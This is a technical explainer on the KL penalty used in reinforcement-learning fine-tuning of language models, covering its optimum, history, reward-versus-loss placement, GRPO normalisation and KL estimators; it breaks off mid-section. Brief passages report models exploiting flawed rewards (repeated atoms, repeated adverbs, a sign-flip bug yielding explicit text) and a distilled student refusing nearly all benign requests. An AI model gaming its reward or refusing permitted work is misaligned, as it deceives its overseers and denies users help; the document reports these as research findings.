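# The KL penalty to a reference model: where it is placed and what it preserves

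## The objective, the reference model and the two directions of KL

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, it generates responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a frozen earlier copy of itself. This copy, called the reference model, is usually the checkpoint at which reinforcement learning began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

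### Policies, rewards and optimisers

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The model in training is a policy whose actions can be treated as single tokens or as whole responses to a prompt.

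In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second neural network. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with supervised learning. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning updated the fine-tuned model to raise its scores. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and its scores can be badly wrong on text unlike anything the labelers saw.

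Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a post-training recipe for open models, introduced the name. In that recipe, a response to a mathematics problem, or to an instruction that a program can verify, earns a fixed positive reward if it passes the check and zero otherwise. The rest of the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, is unchanged.

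Both settings use the policy gradient. For every sampled token, the trainer computes the gradient of the token's log-probability, multiplies it by the token's advantage (how much better the outcome was than expected), and averages over the batch. The resulting update makes tokens from better-than-expected responses more probable and tokens from worse-than-expected responses less probable.

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) observed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this naively often produces destructively large updates. Their method, PPO, takes each token's probability under the policy and divides it by the token's probability under the sampler, the recent copy of the policy that generated the batch. It clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, for instance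 0.8 to 1.2, so that pushing the ratio beyond the band brings no further gain in the objective.

PPO also needs a value function to estimate advantages, typically another network about the size of the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response in ten is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the right response gets an advantage of 3 and each wrong one gets −0.33. This saves considerable memory, because PPO needs the policy, the reference model and the value function, while GRPO needs only the first two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from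 Human Feedback* (2025). The reference model is then the only large extra network, which gives engineers a practical reason to drop the KL penalty too.

### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the definition is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

which is the average of the log-ratio over samples from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q changes the result:

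- Reverse KL = KL(policy || reference), an average over the policy's own samples.
- Forward KL = KL(reference || policy), an average over the reference model's samples.

Some papers swap the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL", so the formula is a safer guide than the name. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) follows the convention used here and describes reverse KL as the typical penalty in GRPO.

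The distribution used for averaging determines which differences count. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, explains that reverse KL heavily penalises a policy for putting substantial probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. It adds little penalty for responses the policy has stopped producing, since they no longer appear in its samples. Forward KL becomes very large when the policy stops producing something the reference model often produces. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset minimises a forward KL, with the data distribution in place of the reference model.

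Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives the wrong one probability 0.9 and the right one 0.1. A policy that always answers correctly has a reverse KL of log(1/0.1), or 2.303 nats. Its forward KL is infinite, because it gives probability zero to a response that the reference model can produce. A reverse-KL penalty can therefore stay finite even when the policy never produces the reference model's most likely response.

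Convenience also favours the reverse direction. The policy has already generated the samples, so a trainer needs one pass of the reference model over the same tokens, after which the difference in log-probabilities gives an estimate. (There are several such estimators, usually labelled k1, k2 and k3, and their gradients differ.)

### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a fixed prompt, write π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model and r(y) for the reward of response y. The objective is

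J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π || π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses from π. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the RLHF objective in this form, averaged over prompts.

It has an exact solution. Putting the KL term inside the expectation and taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1:

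π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

Taking logarithms shows that log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β equals log π*(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the expectation leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π || π*).

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only the last term. That term's minimum is zero, reached when π equals π*. Any other policy falls short of the best possible value by exactly β times its reverse KL from π*. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference, shortened here to "tilted reference".

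*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and training approximates the posterior. On this interpretation, the penalty helps define the target distribution, so removing it changes the target.

The formula implies that if the reference model gives a response probability zero, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A value such as β = 0.04 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

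In the earlier example of a prompt with two responses, the wrong answer has reward 0 and the right one has reward 1. The reference odds of right to wrong are 1 to 9, and the tilt multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.39, so the odds become 7.39 to 9 and the right answer has probability 0.451. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,026 and the probability is 0.9996.

| β | Probability of the right answer at the optimum | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Value of the objective |
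|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.408 | 0.294 | 0.247 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.298 | 6.698 | 0.770 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 | 2.303 | infinite | 1 |

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy is wrong more often than it is right, even though the reward is perfectly accurate. It is right more often than wrong only when β is below 1/log 9, about 0.455. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is almost the same as it would be without a penalty, and its reverse KL is already close to the upper limit of 2.303. The forward KL keeps rising as β falls further and the probability of the wrong answer approaches zero.

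### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalised for departing from a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze a copy, and then used reinforcement learning to teach the network some rules of melody. They maximised E[r]/c − KL(policy || frozen copy), which is the objective above with c in the role of β. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to nearly zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted until its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen copy, about the same as random choice among the 38 available actions would score.

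Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data, keep its output varied, and guard against incomplete or wrong rewards. In their second application, generating strings that encode molecules, a model could exploit the hand-written reward by printing a single nitrogen atom repeatedly or a long chain of carbons, so they had to add more terms to the reward.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to pretrained language models, using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and a reward model fitted to human choices. They subtracted β times the log-ratio, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), from the reward of each response. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments the team fixed a target KL and let a controller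 adjust β:

error = (measured KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured value is 9, the raw error is 0.5, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, in continuations of about 24 tokens. Ten nats is a large allowance because a typical sample is then about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

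Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for spreading its probability. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. For the style tasks it was also part of the task, because labelers judged only style, leaving the penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant. The algebra supports the first reason, because −KL(π || π_ref) is the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability the reference model gives its samples. But the log-probability term, not the entropy, kept the text coherent. In the samples they print, training with no penalty produced strings of repeated adverbs and exclamation marks, and training with only an entropy bonus produced much the same.

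A KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without protecting against a bad objective. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a code change that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote natural language, but it optimised for the lowest human ratings. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon produced only text of that kind.

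They also checked how close training comes to the theoretical optimum, the tilted reference. For a known sentiment reward, they estimated it by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes a significant gap remained, and longer training largely closed it. A given run may therefore stop well short of the optimum.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the formula and two of the reasons for the penalty: it deters collapse onto a single mode, and it stops the policy from producing text too different from the text the reward model was trained on. The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues) gave only a brief justification, that the penalty mitigates over-optimisation of the reward model. It applied the penalty at each token and relied on a separate term, made of pretraining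 gradients, to reverse drops in performance on public benchmarks.

### Distance from the reference model and distance from the sampler

The reference model and the sampler are easy to confuse because both are earlier copies of the policy and training code computes probability ratios against each. In *DeepSeekMath*, the trainer copies the policy into the sampler at every step and generates fresh responses, but it keeps the reference model fixed for many steps. In the iterative version of the algorithm, it replaces the reference model only between rounds of reward-model training.

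PPO's clipping compares the policy only with the sampler. If the right answer in the running example is a single token with probability 0.1, and the ratio is clipped at 1.2, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12 within the first batch. The next batch comes from a new sampler that starts at 0.12, so the limit rises to 0.144. By the twelfth batch, the limit is 0.89. Clipping limits each step, though only loosely because an update can overshoot, and it doesn't limit the total distance the policy moves. With a penalty to the reference model and β = 0.5, the optimum stays at 0.451 however long training continues.

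Sometimes only one of the limits is active. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and made a single update after each round of sampling. At that update the policy and the sampler are still identical, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. The penalty to the reference model was therefore the only explicit check on drift.

The term "KL penalty" adds to the confusion because it can also refer to a limit on distance from the sampler. Schulman and colleagues tested such a penalty, with a β that doubled or halved to hold each update near a target KL. On seven simulated robotics tasks, its best average score was 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping and −0.39 with neither the penalty nor clipping. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty between successive policies, with a coefficient that varies from sample to sample, reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly.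 In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline has a reverse-KL penalty with the usual β = 0.04, but the models train from scratch and have no reference model, so the penalty measures distance from the sampler. Removing it made GRPO collapse when reward was sparse and came only at the end. That result is evidence about stability when a trainer reuses a batch, not about preserving a pretrained model. Similarly, a recipe that is said to have dropped KL may still limit distance from the sampler. Lambert's lecture describes 2026 recipes for tool-using agents that have no penalty to a reference model and focus on controlling drift from the sampler.

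### Placement and protection

A trainer can put the objective's KL term in the reward or in the loss. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted each token's log-ratio from the reward, where it is treated as a constant and no gradient flows through it. *DeepSeekMath* added a KL estimate to the loss and differentiated it directly, to avoid complicating the calculation of advantages. Do both placements optimise towards the same tilted reference?

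The early papers worked mostly with learned or hand-written rewards, and they justified the penalty largely by the flaws of those rewards. That argument is weaker when a program checks the answers; Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Jaques and colleagues had earlier hoped that staying close to the reference model would preserve what it had learned. This reason for the penalty does not depend on the reward being faulty, but only experiments can show how far it holds.

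## The penalty in the reward: charged per token or per response

A penalty in the reward is a fixed number, so it acts on the policy like any other reward. The trainer can subtract part of it at each token or all of it once per response. Both versions start from the same objective, but noise, discounting and normalisation affect them differently.

### From whole responses to tokens

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Write δ_t for the log-ratio of token t, given the tokens before it:

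log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_T

Now average both sides over responses from the policy. The left side becomes the KL of whole responses. On the right, once the earlier tokens are fixed, the average of δ_t is the KL between the two models' next-token distributions. This gives the chain rule, from which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the gradient for sequences:

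KL(π || π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(· | y_<t) || π_ref(· | y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t means the tokens before position t, and the expectation is over texts sampled from the policy. A single δ_t can be negative even though the KL at each position is always at least zero.

Suppose every response has two tokens. The policy and the reference model both choose A or B as the first token with probability 0.5. After A, the policy always writes a token to which the reference model gives probability 0.1. After B, the two models have the same distribution. The KL at the first token is zero. At the second token it is 2.303 nats after A and zero after B, so the total is 0.5 × 2.303, or 1.151 nats. The policy can reduce this total by changing what it writes after A, or by writing A less often.

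### The gradient reaches back from later tokens

The policy appears twice in the formula for KL, once as the weight in the average and once inside the logarithm, so differentiating gives two parts. The part from the logarithm is the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The other part is

∇KL = E[ (δ_1 + … + δ_T) · Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | y_<t) ].

In this form, the log-ratio of the entire response multiplies every token's gradient. But the terms from earlier tokens have no effect on average. Fix the text before token t: every earlier log-ratio is now a constant, and the average of ∇log π(y_t | y_<t) over the possible next tokens is zero, so the product averages to zero too. This argument doesn't cover later tokens, because the choice of token t changes which texts follow and therefore what their log-ratios will be. The result is

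∇KL = E[ Σ_t (δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_T) · ∇log π(y_t | y_<t) ].

In the two-token example, the first token's own log-ratio is zero whether it is A or B. An update based on that log-ratio alone would leave the first choice unchanged, as happens with losses that differentiate a separate KL estimate at each token. The full gradient adds 2.303 after A and nothing after B, so it makes A less probable.

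*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) describes this effect exactly. At each position, the full gradient equals the gradient of a next-token KL to a modified reference model, which multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(−KL of the continuations after that token) and renormalises. In the example, A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and B gets 0.5. While the policy's behaviour after A stays the same, the gradient therefore pushes the probability of A towards 0.05/0.55, or about 0.091. Once the policy matches the reference model after A, the target returns to 0.5.

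Strauss and colleagues call this a future agreement bias, because it favours openings after which the two models agree, even if the openings are improbable. They studied it in on-policy distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher on text the student has written. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student against an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests, but the student trained with the full gradient refused nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, which leaves little room for disagreement, whereas helpful answers can continue in many ways. Repetition has a similar advantage. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the student is stuck in a loop and the teacher's predictions agree with the student's at each token.

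The bias should be much weaker in reinforcement learning, however, than in distillation, where the KL is the whole objective and the student starts far from the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, with every log-ratio at zero, and β scales down whatever disagreement develops. Strauss and colleagues point out that the bias can also help when the opening that is easiest to match leads to a correct answer.

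At the optimum, too, a token's probability depends on the tokens that could follow it. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves this for a student that learns from several teachers, where each token's optimal probability includes a factor summed over all its possible continuations. The tilted reference has the same structure, since its probability for a token is proportional to the reference model's probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations from that token.

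### A charge at every token: PPO

In the PPO form, each token except the last has a reward of −β·δ_t. The last token also earns the task reward R, so its total is R − β·δ_T. Adding up the rewards from token t onwards gives

R − β · (δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_T),

which is exactly the weight that the full gradient requires.

PPO's value network predicts this sum from the text so far, and the trainer subtracts the prediction to get the advantage. The prediction doesn't depend on the next token, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it does reduce noise. If responses usually accumulate another 5 nats from some point on, only the difference from 5 affects the update.

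The gradient matches that of the original objective only when the discount factor γ is 1. Discounting multiplies a reward k tokens ahead by γ^k. At γ = 0.99, a KL penalty 100 tokens ahead keeps 37% of its value, and one 1,000 tokens ahead keeps almost nothing. The task reward at the end shrinks in the same way, so early tokens in a long response get little signal from it or from distant penalties. PPO implementations usually also have a second decay factor, λ, which replaces distant rewards with the value network's predictions of them. This causes no bias if the predictions are accurate.

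The derivation also assumes that the responses come from the current policy. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that reusing a batch requires a correction, such as importance weights or PPO's clipping. A penalty in the reward gets this correction automatically, because it is part of the advantage, which PPO multiplies by the ratio of policy to sampler probabilities.

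### One charge per response: REINFORCE and RLOO

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, can treat the whole response as a single action. The trainer computes R − β·(δ_1 + … + δ_T) once per response and gives every token the same weight. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the mean penalised reward of the other responses from each response's own, so it needs no value network.

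On average this produces the same gradient as the PPO form without discounting, because the extra terms from earlier tokens cancel. In any single response, the weights differ. Here are the log-ratios that multiply β for a response of four tokens, before any baseline:

| Token | Its own log-ratio | Charged per token (this token and later ones) | Charged per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
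| 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The two models agree on the fourth token, yet the per-response form pushes it down as hard as the third. This averages out over many samples but adds noise to a single batch. Tang and Munos point out that dropping earlier terms removes almost half of the products in the gradient estimate. A good baseline for each token is hard to add on top of that because it is difficult to compute.

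One experiment tested two ways of reducing noise in the gradient, adding a leave-one-out baseline and dropping the earlier terms. It distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one on 7,500 mathematics prompts, with four responses per gradient estimate. The full gradient reduced the KL faster than the best method that used only each token's own log-ratio, and both ways of reducing noise sped it up further.

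Fu and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about the later terms. If each log-ratio and each token's gradient is bounded, the worst-case variance of the full gradient grows as T⁴, compared with T² when each token has only its own log-ratio. In a toy experiment that used γ to move between the two methods, variance rose with γ, and at γ = 1 the policy drifted instead of moving steadily to its target. These results come from worst-case bounds and a toy task, whereas Tang and Munos measured language models. On their mathematics prompts, leaving out later tokens evidently did more harm than the noise from including them, but the balance could reverse for much longer responses.

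The penalty also grows with response length. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total log-ratio is 5 for a 500-token response and 50 for a 5,000-token response. With β = 0.01, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.5. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the longer response loses half of it. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty by writing less. This follows from the objective, since the KL over whole responses grows with the number of positions where the models differ. Dividing the penalty by length would remove the pressure towards short answers, but the optimum would no longer be the tilted reference.

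### Losses on the log-ratio of a whole response

Some methods treat the response as one unit without adding a penalty to any reward. They rearrange the formula for the tilted reference to express the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z.

At the optimum, β times a response's log-ratio equals its reward minus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies this to pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. It models the probability of that preference as σ(r_w − r_l), where σ is the logistic function and r_w and r_l are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Replacing each reward with β times the policy's log-ratio makes the constant cancel:

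loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β · log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) )

DPO's implicit reward is β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). With β = 0.1 and log-ratios of 3 for the preferred response and −2 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.2 and the loss is 0.474. The loss includes the reference model but constrains the policy only loosely, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same loss, although both responses are then far less probable than under the reference model and the missing probability has gone to responses outside the dataset. PPO's penalty would apply to those responses as soon as the policy generated them, but DPO has no such check because it trains on fixed pairs.

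Other methods have a numerical reward for each response and fit the log-ratio to it by regression, minimising

½ · ( r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − C )²,

where C is an estimate of the constant, such as the average of the first two terms over a group of responses. The gradient of this loss is −β times the bracket times ∇log π(y). Apart from the factor β, a descent step on the policy's own samples is therefore the REINFORCE update with one charge per response and C as the baseline. The regression can also use responses from other policies, because the bracket is zero at the optimum whichever model wrote the response. According to Tang and Munos, a squared log-ratio is the only regulariser that leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the samples come from elsewhere.

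### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

After subtracting the group's mean (centring), GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which causes trouble when the penalty is already in the reward.

If four correct responses each have a task reward of 1, and their log-ratio sums are 2, 4, 6 and 8 nats, then with β = 0.01 their penalised rewards are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. These have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.0224.

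| Log-ratio sum (nats) | Penalised reward | Advantage with centring only | Advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.94 | −0.01 | −0.45 |
| 8 | 0.92 | −0.03 | −1.34 |

Centring alone gives small advantages, which push equally good responses slightly back towards their relative probabilities in the reference model. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these advantages about 45 times larger, so β acts as if it were 0.45. Choosing a smaller β doesn't help, because with β = 0.0001 the centred advantages and the standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, and the last column is the same. Without a penalty, the four responses would have identical rewards and the group would contribute nothing, but with the penalty in the reward, the group trains the model on the penalty alone, with advantages as large as those from a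 group with a task signal.

In a group with both correct and wrong responses, the penalty has little effect on the advantages. If the first two responses are correct and the last two are wrong, the advantages are 1.02, 0.98, −0.98 and −1.02. A 2-nat gap between two correct responses changes the advantage by 0.04, compared with 0.89 in the all-correct group.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrated the same cancellation with a different added reward, a small bonus for language-model agents that correctly predicted their next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus was the main source of variation. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on simulated household tasks, and each time the advantages were about equally large and success fell to 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored baseline performance. The same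 arithmetic applies to a KL penalty, but the collapse may not, since an agent can exploit a prediction bonus by making its surroundings predictable.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that when the reward is 0 or 1 and the probability of a correct answer is p, GRPO follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. This multiplies the reward's gradient by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99. A penalty inside the reward gets a multiplier as well, so its strength varies from prompt to prompt. They regard this as a distortion because their intended objective leaves the KL term unscaled.

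Their algebra also supports a milder interpretation. With very large groups, the reward and the penalty have the same multiplier, so for each prompt the update still points in the direction of E[r] − β·KL and only the step size changes. With small groups, the two multipliers can differ. If a policy is right 90% of the time, about 66% of groups of four contain only correct answers. In those groups the penalty acts alone, with a multiplier of about 45 in the example above, while in mixed groups the multiplier on the reward is about 2.

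Training runs fit this account. Yao and colleagues put the penalty in GRPO's reward for three model sizes, and all three runs collapsed. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) put the log-ratio in the reward and had stable training with RLOO and Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant. Neither method divides by the standard deviation. The two teams also used different models, values of β and length limits, so Wang's test, which changed only the division, is cleaner evidence.

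*ARES* (2025), which presents a training method for models that reason about images and text, includes a proof that moving the penalty into the reward raises the variance of centred advantages. The increase is small in the example here. When half the responses in a group are correct, the task reward has a variance of 0.25, and the log-ratio sums add 0.01² × 5 = 0.0005, or 0.2%, if they are uncorrelated with correctness.

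Removing the division can cause other problems when there are several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model trained with GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, compared with 0% when the division was removed, although average accuracy barely changed.

### Adding the penalty after normalisation

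Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), the method that Yao and colleagues propose, keeps the division but applies it only to the task reward. The trainer computes the GRPO advantage from the task rewards and then subtracts the charge for the current and later tokens:

advantage of token t = GRPO advantage − β · (δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_T)

For the four correct responses above, the GRPO advantage is zero. Their first tokens get −0.02, −0.04, −0.06 and −0.08, and each later token gets only the sum of the remaining penalties. The change takes about ten lines of code and needs no value network or extra passes through a model. However, it doesn't restore the objective E[r] − β·KL, because normalisation still scales up the reward but no longer scales up the penalty. The penalty therefore has less weight relative to the reward on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never gets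 right.

Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems, with β = 0.01, five responses per prompt and up to 8,192 tokens per response. The scores below are pass@16, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is right.

| Model and test | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MATH500 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 85.3 |
| 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
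| 4B, MATH500 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| 30B, MATH500 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| 30B, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

The 30-billion-parameter model did best with FRPO on all six tests. It also kept a higher entropy, meaning more varied output, and drifted less than with the penalty in the loss. Results were mixed for the smaller models, with FRPO first on three of six tests at 1.7 billion parameters and two of six at 4 billion. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The error estimates come from resampling answers, so they don't capture differences between training runs.

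The comparison with the loss version doesn't isolate the later-token terms either, because FRPO multiplies its penalty by the ratio of policy to sampler probabilities and the standard penalty in the loss lacks this correction.

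## The penalty in the loss: three estimators and their gradients

In GRPO, the trainer estimates the KL at each token, adds β times the estimate to the loss, and computes the gradient by automatic differentiation. *DeepSeekMath* used an estimator that measures KL accurately from few samples. But the loss changes the model only through its gradient, and differentiating an accurate KL estimate can give the gradient of a different objective, or a gradient that averages to zero.

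### Estimating KL from samples

John Schulman, lead author of the PPO paper, described the three usual estimators in a 2020 blog post. Each uses a response y sampled from the policy. Writing δ for its log-ratio, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), they are:

- k1 = δ
- k2 = ½ · δ²
- k3 = exp(−δ) − 1 + δ

The average of k1 is the reverse KL by definition, but its individual values vary widely and can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is close to the KL only when the two models are similar. k3 adds the term π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples because the reference probabilities sum to 1, so k3 also averages to the reverse KL. The added term is large when δ is very negative, which cancels much of the noise in k1 and keeps k3 from going below zero.

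Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, derive k3 differently, as the sampled form of a generalised KL for quantities that need not sum to 1. This KL includes a correction for the difference between the two totals, which is zero on average for ordinary probabilities.

In the running example, the reference model assigns probability 0.1 to the right answer and 0.9 to the wrong one. If training has raised the right answer's probability to 0.5, the true reverse KL is 0.511 nats.

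| Estimator | Value on the right answer | Value on the wrong answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.609 | −0.588 | 0.511 | 1.099 |
| k2 | 1.295 | 0.173 | 0.734 | 0.561 |
| k3 | 0.809 | 0.212 | 0.511 | 0.299 |

k3 has an even larger advantage near the reference model. If the right answer has probability 0.12, the KL is only 0.0021. The standard deviation of k1 is 0.067, about 32 times the quantity it estimates, while that of k3 is 0.005. Tang and Munos found the same pattern with distributions over 100 options. With few samples, k2 and k3 had smaller errors than k1. With many samples, the error of k2 stopped falling because its average is wrong.

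k3 loses its advantage when the policy has almost stopped producing something the reference model often produces. Suppose the policy's probability of the right answer reaches 0.999. The KL is then 2.292, and k3 is 1.40 on the right answer and 892 on the wrong one. About 90% of batches of 100 responses contain no wrong answer, and in those batches k3 gives an estimate of 1.40, which is far too low, while k1 gives 2.30. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a narrow normal distribution and a wide one. The true KL was 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples, k1 averaged 1.13 in each, while the k3 averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. The variance of k3 is infinite in this case, so even 10,000 samples are too few for a reliable estimate.

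### What automatic differentiation leaves out

The average of an estimator k over the policy's samples is Σ π(y) · k(y). As with the KL itself, the gradient has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y)]

The first part comes from the change in the estimate for a given response, and the second from the change in how often the policy produces that response. Automatic differentiation returns only the first part, because the training code receives the sampled text as fixed data. When the penalty is in the reward instead, the estimate is a fixed number, so only the second part remains.

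For a response that consists of a single choice, the gradients of the three losses follow in a line or two each.

**k1.** The reference model is frozen, so ∇k1 is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero over the policy's samples. This gradient does not depend on the reference model, so k1 in the loss cannot pull the policy towards it.

**k2.** By the chain rule, ∇k2 = δ · ∇log π(y). The weight δ is the same as when k1 is placed in the reward. The average of ∇k2 is the gradient of the reverse KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

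**k3.** Differentiating gives (1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)) · ∇log π(y). The 1 contributes nothing on average. In the rest, π(y) cancels against the sampling probability, leaving −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y). This is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref || π). (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse KL", contrary to the usage here.)

The example confirms the result. A single parameter, the logit, controls the probability of the right answer. At probability 0.5, ∇log π is 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. These are also the k1 gradients, and they average to zero. The k2 gradients are 0.805 and 0.294, which average to 0.549, and the k3 gradients are both 0.4. Direct differentiation confirms that the k2 average is the gradient of the reverse KL and the k3 average is the gradient of the forward KL.

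The pull towards the reference model in k3 comes entirely from the term added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos multiply this term by an arbitrary number λ. Every choice of λ leaves the average estimate correct, but the gradient of the loss becomes λ times the forward-KL gradient, so the pull vanishes when λ = 0. Adjusting λ to improve the KL estimate would therefore unintentionally change the strength of the penalty.

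### How strongly each loss pulls

Each of the three gradients is a coefficient times ∇log π(y), and Liu and colleagues compare the losses by this coefficient. When it is positive, a descent step makes the response y less probable.

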